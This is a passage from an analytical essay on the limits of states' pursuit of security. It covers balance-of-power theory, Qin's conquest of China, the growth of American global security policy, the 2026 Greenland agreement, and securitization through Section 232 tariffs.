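He is right to be cautious, because states have spent more on interest than on defence before and prospered. According to PolicyEd, an educational project of the Hoover Institution, American interest payments last exceeded defence spending in 1934, and eleven years later the United States was the strongest power in the world. Its defence budget in 1934 was tiny. Interest payments can exceed defence spending as easily when a government disarms because it feels safe as when it has crippling debts.

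Britain spent more on debt interest than on its army and navy for nearly four decades after Waterloo. In those years it took Hong Kong, New Zealand, Sindh and the Punjab. Indian taxpayers supported the forces that conquered Sindh and the Punjab, so Britain's debts in London did little to limit its expansion.

### Will the others combine?

Other states can also make expansion harder, and enough resistance can make a conquest impossible. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states care first about keeping their positions in the system, not about gaining as much power as possible. When one state grows too strong, the others build up their own forces and ally with each other. Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) quotes his analogy: "As nature abhors a vacuum, so international politics abhors unbalanced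 power." States tend to join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them.

Waltz's argument supports the defensive realists' preference for moderate power, and modern Europe fits it. Coalitions frustrated Louis XIV as well as the European powers that Mearsheimer lists as failures. But Waltz thought the same pattern should appear wherever states live under anarchy and want to survive, and testing that claim requires evidence from outside Europe.

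*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore looks elsewhere. The book edited by Kaufman and colleagues covers the same project at greater length. The project's eight case studies include the Assyrian Middle East, the Greeks and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The researchers asked whether one power came to dominate and whether others had tried to stop it, since an alliance can form and still lose. They counted a state as balancing only if it acted against the power that might dominate the whole system, so joining the strongest power against a local enemy did not count.

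In these cases, one power came to dominate "over and over again". The choice of cases may partly explain this, because Assyria, Rome and Qin are famous for having won. Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common in the book's wider survey, which covers more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. The survey counts decades, so a four-century empire weighs more than a one-century balance. Even so, resistance has failed much more often than Waltz's theory implies, and Europe looks like the exception.

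Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why resistance fails, besides each state's hope that another will do the fighting. Early on, nobody can be sure which rising power is the dangerous one. A government that wants to copy a rival's army or tax system also has to overcome opposition from people at home who would lose from the reform.

Even a dominant power has limits, and the most important may be how well it can govern what it takes. Kaufman and colleagues also mention people's attachment to their local identity, which encourages revolt, and the new powers an empire meets at the edge of the system as it expands. Assyria faced all of these problems. It invaded Egypt and took Memphis in 671 BC, but it never controlled Babylonia securely. In 612 BC the Babylonians and the Medes, a people from beyond its eastern frontier, destroyed Assyria's capital.

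Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that they provide strong evidence against balance as the normal condition of world politics, though he thought a weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive. Resistance seems fairly regular where there are exactly three great powers. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three such systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in China, and argues that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest.

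Yet each of these systems eventually came under a single ruler. One reason, the same study suggests, is that when one of the three powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. Around 200 BC, the kings of Macedon and Syria both attacked the possessions of a weakened Egypt. Two smaller states, Rhodes and Pergamum, felt threatened and asked Rome for help. By 30 BC Rome controlled the whole eastern Mediterranean.

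### How Qin overcame both limits

In China, resistance worked for more than three centuries before it failed. A coalition checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, overexpanded, and fell to a neighbour a generation later. Wei tried to subdue its neighbours in the fourth century BC and lost badly to Qi, and a coalition crushed Qi in 284 BC. The record up to 360 BC already gave good reason to agree with Waltz.

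Qin, on the western edge, was then weaker than the other great powers. From 356 BC its rulers replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability, gave land to registered men, taxed them heavily, and conscripted soldiers from the whole population. By Hui's count, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers in the three centuries before these reforms. It started 51 of the 95 that followed, and won 47 of those 51.

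The other states responded to those 51 wars with only eight alliances. Qin defeated or broke up five, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. Meanwhile, Qin's six rivals kept attacking one another for small gains, in 27 of the 95 wars. They also had reason to be confused about the danger, because Qi looked stronger than Qin for decades. By the time they had ruined Qi, most of them were too weak to stop Qin.

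Qin also used deceit to divide its opponents. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. The king abandoned the alliance, but Qin gave him only six *li*.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the other states can still stop a rising power at this point. Ten years later a coalition under a single commander did defeat Qin. Qin then bribed officials in Wei, the commander's state, to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the coalition dissolved.

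Qin limited the cost of fighting far from home by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. It turned conquered territory into prefectures under its own officials, who could collect taxes and conscript soldiers. Each conquest helped supply the next, as in the version of the province example where the state never stops. Qin's armies also killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that its rivals could not recover.

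After Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC, no other Chinese state was left to resist it, but further expansion still put a burden on its subjects. The First Emperor ignored this and pushed outward on several frontiers at once. He demanded so much tax, military service and forced labour that many of his subjects had little to lose by rebelling, and rebellion brought down the dynasty soon after his death. The Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire with the help of Qin's administrative system.

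### How reliable have the limits been?

Hui thinks Europe escaped a similar conquest partly because its would-be conquerors financed their wars badly. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, took out loans they could not sustain and sold public offices. These methods produced armies quickly but left the rulers close to bankruptcy and unable to absorb what they won. Kennedy compared them to "punch-drunk boxers". If Hui is right, Europe's escape from conquest, which is Waltz's best evidence that resistance stops expansion, is partly evidence that costs stop it. Revolutionary France removed many of these weaknesses by introducing conscription and a national tax system, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating Europe as Qin had dominated China.

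Resistance also depends on how a strong state behaves. Stephen Walt has long argued that states combine against threats, not power alone, which may explain why so few combined against the United States after the Cold War. With less opposition, it used force more often. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, found that American interventions were more frequent after 1990 than before. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, considered other countries' reactions to Donald Trump's threats unsurprising.

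Resistance has therefore been unreliable. In the longest record available, it failed to prevent domination by one power about half the time. Cost has been a more reliable limit, because no empire has ever been able to afford the whole world. But it has often stopped rulers only after they had expanded well beyond what they could prudently afford, and cheaper ways to move armies or govern conquests have repeatedly made further expansion affordable.

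A limit set by cost can still last for centuries if a state can get most of what it wants without conquest. Ming China annexed Vietnam in 1407 and gave it up twenty years later, after a long and expensive rebellion. According to Oxford University Press, Chinese rulers made few attempts to conquer Vietnam, Korea or Japan, and relied on tribute, gifts and ceremony to maintain their superior rank. The kings of Korea and Vietnam kept their thrones and acknowledged the emperor as their superior, and he did not have to pay for garrisons in either country.

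## How did American security policy come to cover the whole world?

At the end of the Second World War, the United States made roughly half the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs. It could afford far more than Philip II or the First Emperor, and few countries wanted to ally against it. Its policy since then is therefore good evidence of what a state wants when costs and opponents do little to restrain it. American officials said they wanted security, but what they said they had to defend kept growing, from the country itself to the western hemisphere, then to the balance of power in Europe and Asia, and finally to an American lead over everyone else.

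### From the coast to the far shore

According to Preston's *Total Defense* (2025), Americans before the 1930s understood national defence as keeping invaders off their own soil. President James Monroe had warned European powers in 1823 to stay out of the Americas, but most people trusted the oceans to keep them safe. Samuel Moyn reports in *Why America Got a Warfare State, Not a Welfare State* (The New Republic) that Preston places the change in this understanding between 1937 and 1942, under Franklin Roosevelt.

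Roosevelt's New Deal insured citizens against old age, illness and unemployment. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Total Defense*, Preston sees the same thinking in Roosevelt's foreign policy. People buy insurance before anything goes wrong, and a government that thinks this way will act against distant dangers before they come close. But the comparison doesn't show how much insurance is enough, and people who still feel unsafe can always buy more.

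Aircraft made the oceans seem narrower. Roosevelt told Congress in May 1940 that a bomber could fly from the fjords of Greenland to New England in six hours. Germany had just occupied Denmark, which owned Greenland. In April 1941 the Danish envoy in Washington signed an agreement letting the United States defend Greenland. In July American troops landed in Iceland, extending the hemisphere the United States defended to include an island that most geographers placed in Europe.

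Nicholas Spykman, a colleague of Wolfers at Yale, argued in 1942 that defending only the Western Hemisphere would not keep the United States safe. If Germany and Japan controlled Europe and Asia, they would have more people and industry than the Americas and could cut the United States off from materials such as rubber and tin. He concluded that the United States had to keep power in both regions divided among several states. Mearsheimer's regional hegemon has the same worry, but Spykman was writing when Germany already held most of Europe.

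### Bases before an enemy

American planners started work on a worldwide network of post-war bases while the Soviet Union was still an ally. According to a 1984 article by the historian Melvyn Leffler, reprinted as *The American Conception of National Security* (2019), their aims included control of the Atlantic and Pacific, distant bases, landing rights at many more airfields, and access to the resources of Europe and Asia, which they also wanted to keep from any enemy. They did not expect Stalin to start a war, because they knew he was weak and thought he wanted to avoid one. But they still felt threatened, because they had learned from the last war to fear any state that might one day control those resources.

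American policy toward Turkey is an example. In 1945 the Soviet Union asked Turkey for some territory and a base at the Dardanelles, a strait on the route from the Mediterranean to the Black Sea. According to *Strategy, Diplomacy, and the Cold War* (Leffler, 1985), American officials reasoned that aircraft could close the strait whoever had a base there, so the Soviets would want more bases in the eastern Mediterranean. Those bases could threaten Britain's oil and communications. The officials thought the British Empire might then break up, the Soviet Union might come to control Europe and Asia, and the United States would be exposed.

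If each of those five later steps had an even chance of following the one before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 per cent. That risk is worth some effort to prevent, but it is much less alarming than the last step sounds on its own.

The evidence available in 1946 was fairly reassuring. The United States estimated that Soviet forces in Europe fell from about 2 million to 1.5 million between May and September, and that those inside the Soviet Union fell from 5 million to 2.7 million. Loy Henderson, who ran the State Department's Near Eastern office, had advised against formally objecting to the Soviet requests because the United States was seeking similar rights in places such as Iceland, Greenland, Panama and the Azores.

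American officials wanted to use Turkey's position if war came, without promising to defend the country. They gave it military aid from 1947, then began to fear that the investment would be wasted if Turkey doubted their support. In 1952 Turkey joined NATO, and the United States had a new frontier to defend. The sequence resembles the one Galbraith described among colonial governors.

Leffler called his 1992 history of these years *A Preponderance of Power*, after a phrase American planners used. In 1952 State Department officials wrote that seeking anything less than preponderant power would mean choosing defeat. Leffler thought the planners had been wise to rebuild Western Europe and Japan, but foolish in much of the poorer world, where they exaggerated both the danger and the value of what they might lose.

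### Which places could America afford to lose?

George Kennan, a diplomat who had served in Moscow, gave the policy its name in an anonymous article in July 1947, which called for the "containment" of Soviet pressure at "constantly shifting geographical and political points". Walter Lippmann, whose definition of security Wolfers used, attacked the idea in columns that he published as *The Cold War*. He thought it let the Soviet Union choose where to compete. He also thought the United States would have to support many weak client states around the Soviet border, and either abandon or fight for any that got into trouble. He had argued in 1943 that a country should keep its commitments within its power, with a comfortable surplus of power to spare.

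Kennan later said that he had agreed with much of this criticism and had expressed himself badly. By 1948 he was arguing that only five places could produce the forces for a major modern war: the United States, Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union, and Germany with its industrial neighbours. Moscow held one, and he thought American policy should keep it from getting another. This limited what the United States needed to defend. A communist victory in China would be unwelcome, but China had little industry then and could not threaten the United States.

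Paul Nitze, who succeeded him as head of the State Department's planning staff, gave a very different answer. He led the drafting of the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret report to President Harry Truman, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the communists had won in China. Nitze's team wrote that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". Their example was Czechoslovakia, where communists had seized power in 1948. The coup had changed little in material terms, because the country's factories were already at Soviet disposal, but they thought it had done damage in "the intangible scale of values".

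Intangible losses can't be measured the way Kennan measured industrial capacity. If a coup in a small country matters because of what people elsewhere conclude from it, no country can safely be treated as unimportant. The argument has some force, since West Europeans deciding whether to resist Soviet pressure did watch how the United States treated its other friends. But as Lippmann complained, it also turns any place an opponent chooses into a vital interest.

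NSC-68, which Paul Nitze's team drafted in 1950, called for building a "healthy international community" as well as containing the Soviet Union. It said the United States would probably pursue the first goal "even if there were no Soviet threat". By the 1950s, then, American security policy already aimed to shape the international environment, and that aim could outlast the Soviet threat.

The same report, Nitze's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950), suggests that the United States was not close to its cost limit. American output was $250 billion a year, against $65 billion planned for the Soviet Union, and the military took 6 or 7 per cent of American output. Nitze's team thought the country could put more than half its resources into arms and foreign aid in an emergency. Spending was held down by a decision about how to divide the country's wealth. An introduction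 to the report quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson as saying that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government.

Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea, with Stalin's approval, invaded the South in June 1950. According to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*, the request for the armed services rose from less than $13 billion that spring to more than $60 billion in 1951. Defence spending was about 14 per cent of national output in 1953. After the armistice it stayed near 10 per cent for the rest of the decade, well above its pre-war level.

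The Vietnam War tested the two views. Successive presidents feared that losing South Vietnam would discredit American promises everywhere, while Kennan told the Senate in 1966 that the country was not worth the war. Some 58,000 Americans died there. When the South fell in 1975, communists also took Laos and Cambodia, but the wider losses the presidents had feared did not follow. Thailand, Japan and Western Europe did not change sides, and the Soviet Union collapsed sixteen years later.

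### A plan to have no rivals

In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, officials under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney circulated a secret draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, which sets priorities for the American armed forces. "Our first objective is to prevent the reemergence of a new rival," they wrote, according to excerpts published by the Middle East research organisation MERIP (1992). They wanted to prevent any hostile power from dominating a region whose resources could support global power, and they named Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet territory and Southwest Asia. The list resembles Kennan's, with the Persian Gulf's oil added.

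Pentagon planners also worried about friendly countries. According to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), they counted Japan and Western Europe as potential competitors and wanted to look after those countries' interests well enough that they would not feel a need to challenge American leadership. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Cool to U.S. Sharing Its Power* (1992) reported that the planners' draft rejected calls to share power with other countries.

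Someone leaked the draft to the New York Times, and White House and State Department officials called it "dumb". Some analysts warned that its tone might encourage other countries to arm. In the newspaper's report, *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy*, the Pentagon's spokesman replied that the aim was only to prevent "a hostile superpower". Cheney's staff then removed the words about a new rival but kept most of the ideas.

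One of their revisions recalls the imperial frontiers. They wrote that the United States had "great depth for our strategic position" because no hostile, undemocratic power dominated any critical region, and that it should use this depth to keep threats small. In military usage, depth normally means the ground an invader has to cross, but here it covered most of the world.

Cheney's staff proposed to keep the American lead after the Soviet threat that had justified it was gone, but they assumed that Cold War budgets were over and looked for cheaper ways to stay ahead. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, the United States cut its defence spending by about a third in real terms, and from about 6 per cent of output to 3. It also brought home roughly two thirds of its troops in Europe. This looks more like Gilpin's rule than an insatiable desire for security, because a state that put safety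 above everything else would have kept spending. With its main competitor gone, the United States could have a larger lead for less money.

Habit also explains part of this expansion. In The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?*, Zalmay Khalilzad, whose office drafted the guidance, recalls that Cheney credited him with discovering "a new rationale for our role in the world". If Khalilzad remembers correctly, Cheney took the role for granted and was glad to find a reason for it.

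Nitze's team had set out the goal of shaping the wider world forty years earlier. The open aim of staying ahead of allies as well as enemies was newer, and it lasted. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration wrote that American forces should be strong enough to dissuade adversaries from trying to equal them.

### Why the aims grew

The Soviet danger was real in Europe. Stalin imposed communist governments on the countries his armies occupied, blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and approved the attack on South Korea. Communist parties were also growing without the help of his soldiers. Italy's grew from 5,000 members in 1943 to 1.7 million in 1945, according to the College Board's *Cold War and Global Hegemony, 1945-1991*. The Soviet danger explains NATO and the timing of the 1950 build-up well, but it cannot explain the plans for bases drawn up during the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union,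 or the 1992 defense guidance.

Growing capability can explain both cases. The British historian John A. Thompson argued in *A Sense of Power* (2015) that Americans took on a global role mainly because they knew they were strong enough to shape the world with sacrifices they could bear. Wolfers had suspected something similar. But strength only makes a policy possible. In the 1920s the United States already had the world's largest economy, yet it kept a small army and stayed out of the League of Nations.

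Other historians emphasize what Americans wanted to do with their strength. Curt Cardwell has argued that American leaders fought the Cold War more to preserve a liberal world economy than to contain the Soviet Union. Europeans were buying more from America than they could pay for, and Marshall Plan aid was due to end in 1952. Military spending abroad would keep dollars flowing to them. Layne's account of American hegemony is similar. These motives help explain why American aims outlasted the Soviet Union, but they don't explain as well why Congress funded those aims only after the invasion of South Korea.

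In an earlier article, from 1992, Thompson described a long tradition of exaggerating American vulnerability. Presidents had several reasons for wanting an active policy, but they found that fear persuaded voters best. In October 1941 Roosevelt announced that he had a secret German map dividing South America into vassal states. The map was almost certainly a British forgery. Leffler likewise found that Truman and his advisers simplified the situation in Greece and Turkey to win support for aid. On this view, speeches about danger are poor evidence of how frightened the speakers were.

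The American political scientist Christopher Fettweis thinks American leaders' fears are often sincere as well as mistaken. He has argued that they see more danger in the world than the leaders of much weaker allies do, and that great power tends to bring insecurity. A country with interests everywhere can find a threat to one of them in the news on any day.

The Soviet threat best explains American policy in Europe between 1947 and 1950, while American capability best explains how far the policy spread and why it continued. Fear and ideology helped leaders win support for the policy, and some leaders came to believe their own arguments.

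### Did Americans feel safer after 1991?

If a state seeks power only because it is afraid, it should become less afraid as its lead over rivals grows. This seems to have happened briefly in the United States. In April 1991 Colin Powell, the country's highest-ranking military officer, said he was "running out of demons" and was down to Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung. The defense cuts of the 1990s suggest that many people agreed.

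The sense of safety that followed the Cold War did not last. In 1993 James Woolsey, about to become head of the CIA, told senators that the country had killed a dragon but now lived in a jungle full of poisonous snakes. In a 2009 Pew Research Center survey of members of the Council on Foreign Relations, about seven in ten said the world was at least as dangerous for the United States as it had been during the Cold War. Three years later General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the most dangerous time of his life, though he had been ten during the Cuban missile crisis.

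Some of these claims should be discounted, because generals and intelligence chiefs usually make them to the people who set their budgets. The attacks of September 2001 had also killed nearly 3,000 people, and defence spending rose from 3 per cent of output to nearly 5 over the following decade. Wolfers's remark about countries that lose an unusual degree of safety fits the United States after 2001 as well as it did in 1952. The record suggests that fear follows shocks much more closely than it follows the balance of power. The United States intervened more often after 1990, perhaps out of fear or perhaps because no one could stop it.

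### A smaller area and a claim to own it

Donald Trump's second administration rejected much of the policy it inherited. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) puts the western hemisphere first among regions, ahead of Asia and Europe. The Atlantic Council's *Experts react* (2025) notes that the strategy rejects the post-Cold War pursuit of permanent American domination. The Washington Examiner's *NSS emphasizes Trump's 'America First' prioritization of US's backyard* quotes a passage on moving forces away from areas that have become less important to American security.

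The administration sought a larger role in the Western Hemisphere, promising in a passage quoted by Fox News to enforce the Monroe Doctrine, restore American "preeminence" and protect access to "key geographies". Chatham House's *The 'Trump Corollary' in the US security strategy brings a new focus* (2025) interprets the strategy as a claim to political, economic, commercial and military control. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The administration also still meant to stop any other power from dominating the rest of the world.

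Greenland is the clearest case of a demand to own territory. Trump talked of buying the island in 2019 and revived the idea before returning to office. On 9 January 2026, he argued that Russia or China would take Greenland if the United States did not, and that the 1951 agreement allowing American bases there was not enough because countries defend what they own (Reuters, 2026). The White House kept a military option open, according to Axios' *Trump's Greenland threats leave allies sweating* (2026).

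Greenland matters for defence because it lies under the shortest route for missiles between Russia and the eastern United States, and the Pituffik base in the north-west helps to detect them. The case for owning the island was much weaker. Trump said that Russian and Chinese ships were all around it, but a senior Nordic diplomat who had seen NATO intelligence told the Financial Times that there were none, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster with its own interest in the matter. The United States had also closed most of its bases there, including Narsarsuaq in 1958 and Sondrestrom in 1992. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026) explains that the old agreement required the United States to consult Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes, but this requirement was hardly the reason its presence had stayed small.

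These objections don't answer one security argument for owning Greenland. Greenlanders have a legal route to independence, and a future government could want the Americans out, so a fearful state would rather own the island than rely on a treaty. But threatening to take land from an ally endangers the alliance that already protects the island, so the attempt could easily make the United States less safe.

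Trump gave another reason when he told the New York Times that owning Greenland was "psychologically needed for success", in an interview discussed in RTÉ's *Trump's Greenland confession exposes his real motives*. According to Israel Hayom (2026), he said that ownership was psychologically important to him and that another president might feel differently. This reason is closer to Morgenthau's account of power than to Herz's.

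On 21 January, Trump withdrew a threat of tariffs on eight European countries and announced a "framework" for a deal (AFP, 2026, *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal*). He still expected to own the land under the bases (Ma, 2026, *Trump backed down from NATO tariffs over Greenland*). The agreement that the three governments signed on 22 September did not give him that land and reaffirmed Danish sovereignty (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*). The United States may expand Pituffik and set up new defence areas at Narsarsuaq, which it had abandoned 68 years earlier, and at Mestersvig in the east. It may propose others, subject to mutual agreement on the details. Countries outside NATO may not have military installations or keep forces in Greenland (Grieshaber, 2026, *What to know about the agreement signed by President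 Trump*). This ban addresses the danger Trump had described in January without any transfer of land.

American leaders had tried to acquire Greenland before. In 1946 Truman's administration offered Denmark $100 million in gold for the island, and when the Danes declined, it settled for base rights, agreed in 1951. Both times American leaders accepted access instead of ownership, probably because taking the island from a friendly country would have done far more harm than owning it could do good.

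A security policy that covers a smaller area can therefore place larger demands on the people who live there. Nobody in 1992 proposed to own Western Europe or East Asia. American influence there depended on bases that host governments agreed to and on allies who wanted protection. The United States' neighbours are weaker, and a president who distrusts alliances can imagine replacing them with ownership. A state that narrows its policy in this way tries to influence fewer places, but it may also become less willing to share control of them.

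Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's approved it on 19 November by 109 to none. Denmark hoped this would settle the matter, according to Jacobsen and Little (2026), in *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*. When reporters asked Trump a week later about reducing American troops in Europe, he said that "we got Greenland" and that this had made him feel a little differently about the allies, according to Percival (2026), in *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim*. A Danish official replied that Trump had not got Greenland.

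## Can the meaning of security grow without limit?

On 28 October 2026, six days before Greenland's parliament approved the defence agreement, Trump signed a proclamation about robots. According to *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026), the Commerce Department had found that foreign robots and industrial machinery endangered the United States, which needs such machines to build tanks, ships and aircraft but makes too few of its own.

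A government that starts counting more things as threats can want more security without wanting more land. Wolfers complained in 1952 that people could attach the phrase "national security" to almost any policy. Later scholars asked how an issue gets that label and what changes when it does.

### Calling something a threat

In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treated the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. He argued that when officials call a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

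Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea into a fuller theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually a leader or official, presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something, called the referent object. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take emergency measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind", a phrase that E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes from the book. The whole process is called securitization, and a speaker who fails to convince the audience has only attempted it.

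A minister who says cheap foreign grain is ruining farmers is making an ordinary political argument. If the minister instead says that a country unable to feed itself could not survive a blockade, and parliament agrees to let the government ban imports by decree, the minister has securitized grain.

The three scholars applied this to five sectors, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists as military, political, economic, societal and environmental. In the military sector, the threat is usually to the state itself. In the political sector it may be to a form of government, in the economic sector to an industry, and in the environmental sector to a species or the climate. In the societal sector, the threat is to the identity of a nation or a religious community. A country can defend the same border for centuries, but immigrants, foreign television and the European Union can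 all seem to threaten its identity.

Wæver warned that people who keep saying security is "also" about something else will extend it to the entire political agenda. Calling an issue a security problem encourages habits from war, such as looking for an enemy and leaving the problem to the state. Those habits suit an invasion better than pollution, which nobody intends and a country's own citizens help cause. He preferred desecuritization, which means returning an issue to ordinary politics, where people can bargain and disagree about it.

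### From steel to trumpets

American trade law shows how broadly security can be interpreted. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president, after a Commerce Department investigation, restrict imports that "threaten to impair the national security". The law does not define national security. It also requires officials to recognise the close relation between the nation's economic welfare and its security, so harm to almost any industry could count as a security threat.

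In 2018 Trump used the law to put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium from most countries. In the theory's terms, he was the speaker, and the thing in danger was the country's ability to make metal for weapons and infrastructure. The tariffs were the exceptional measure, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to set them. Trump's defence secretary, Jim Mattis, told the Commerce Department that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American output of each metal.

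The audience is harder to identify. Congress had consented in 1962 by passing a law written for the Cold War, so Trump needed only a finding from his own Commerce Secretary. Such a law makes securitization much easier, because the audience accepts the claim once and later presidents can keep relying on that acceptance.

The tariffs then spread much as buffer zones do. A tariff on steel raises costs for an American firm that makes nails, while foreign competitors can still make nails from cheap steel and sell them in the United States. To protect the firm, the government has to tax imported nails as well. In 2020 Trump extended the tariffs to 13 product codes for goods made from the two metals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum* (2026). In 2025 his administration let American businesses request more additions, and that August it added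 407 categories, including bulldozers, railcars and furniture, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Adds 407 Product Categories to Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2025).

A year later officials proposed 14 more items. KPMG (2026) lists floor safes, fire extinguishers and some brass instruments among them. TechFreedom (2026), a free-market American think tank, filed a comment noting that the tariff code for brass instruments covers trumpets, cornets and tubas.

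CSIS's *Section 232 Explained* counts 13 new investigations between March 2025 and June 2026, covering goods from semiconductors and medicines to coal. The timber investigation led to a 25 per cent tariff on kitchen cabinets and bathroom vanities. William Reinsch, the trade specialist who compiled the list, thinks most of the listed goods have some plausible link to national security, but that kitchen cabinets "don't pass the laugh test".

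The list has also shrunk at times. In April 2026 Trump removed the tariffs from hundreds of products that contained little steel or aluminium, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*. After the investigations of critical minerals, aircraft and robots, he ordered talks or monitoring and imposed no new tariffs for now. Law360's *Trump Declines Tariffs On Wind Turbines, For Now* reports that he did the same for wind turbines. Reinsch's explanation is that tariffs on some of these goods would have hurt the American industries that depend on them. Calling robots a threat cost almost nothing, but taxing them would have made American factories more expensive to equip. Gilpin's cost limit therefore still constrained the government's actions, though it hardly affected which goods were called threats.

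### Who can refuse?

American judges have mostly let presidents decide what Section 232 covers. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed President Ford to charge fees on imported oil. In 2020, a federal appeals court relied on that decision to reject steel importers' argument that Congress had given away too much of its power. The same court upheld the tariffs on nails in 2023.

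The Supreme Court was stricter about another law. *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal* (Popli, 2026) reports that the justices ruled six to three in February 2026 that Trump could not impose tariffs by claiming a national emergency. They were deciding what the emergency law permitted, which is easier for a court than deciding whether the country is in danger. The ruling left the Section 232 tariffs in place and gave the administration another reason to call its trade problems threats to national security.

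The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, signed in 1947, contains a security exception. Article XXI lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations. During the drafting, an American delegate warned against wording so broad that countries could use security as a cover for commercial measures.

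For decades governments avoided testing the security exception. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that a country may judge what its security requires, but that panels can check whether an emergency exists. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine plainly qualified as one. In December 2022 other panels ruled against the American metal tariffs because worldwide overproduction of steel was not an emergency of that kind. The United States replied that no outside body could review its security decisions. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked every appointment, so the rulings never took effect.

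### Counting threats

Nobody has a good single measure of how far the meaning of security has widened. There were about two dozen Section 232 investigations from 1962 to 2016 and 13 in the sixteen months after March 2025, but this increase mostly reflects one president's preference for tariffs rather than a broader meaning of security.

Another approach is to count the national emergencies that presidents have declared under a 1976 law. By 2025 there were more than 80, and roughly half were still in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency every year for more than four decades. These figures also overstate the growth of fear, because a president usually has to declare an emergency to impose economic sanctions, and sanctions have become much more common.

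Official strategies are a better guide to what governments say they fear. *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time* (Chin, Skinner and Yoo, 2023) maps the content of the strategies that Congress has required from presidents since 1986. But a topic's appearance in a strategy does not prove that anyone spent money on it.

In April 2014 Xi Jinping named eleven kinds of national security for China, from territory and the armed forces to culture and ecology. By 2022 the official list had grown to twenty, with additions such as food, the deep sea and the polar regions. Wæver had noticed a similarly broad definition in Cold War Europe, where communist governments treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a security matter, while Western governments defined security mainly in military terms. He thought the difference came from legitimacy, since a government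 that fears its own people has more to fear. This may help explain the Chinese list, but it explains the American one less well.

### Why threats stay on the list

In *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Drezner (2024) describes a "ratchet effect" in American policy, in which officials keep adding security concerns and seldom remove any. He attributes much of this to how voters assign blame. They rarely punish a government for warning about a danger that never arrives, but they remember a danger that it played down. In 2018 Trump's first administration closed the National Security Council's office for global health and biodefence, and critics held this against it when COVID-19 spread two years later.

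Funding also gives people a reason to call things security matters. An agency can count on funding as long as official strategies describe its subject as a security matter, and officials who have spent years studying a country do not want to hear that it no longer matters. Campaigners with no interest in defence also use the security label, because Congress funds the Pentagon more readily than the State Department.

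New presidents have usually kept their predecessors' security concerns and added their own. George W. Bush's administration kept the Clinton administration's concern with poverty and disease, and Biden's kept Trump's emphasis on competition with China and Russia. Drezner also thinks pessimism lengthens the list of concerns. In the 1990s American officials expected Russia and China to become more like the United States, so they could be patient. Officials who expect their country to decline see every problem as a possible turning point.

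A government's list of security concerns can stop growing even if it drops concerns only occasionally. If it adds five a year and each has a one-in-ten chance of being dropped in any year, the list levels off at about 50. If the chance is one in a hundred, it levels off at about 500. At a steady rate of additions, the list would grow without limit only if the government never dropped anything. In its 2025 strategy, Trump's second administration dismissed climate change as a concern and complained that earlier strategies had tried to cover too much. It also put migration and industrial supplies near the centre of national security, so it was partly replacing some concerns with others.

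### A modest wish with many objects

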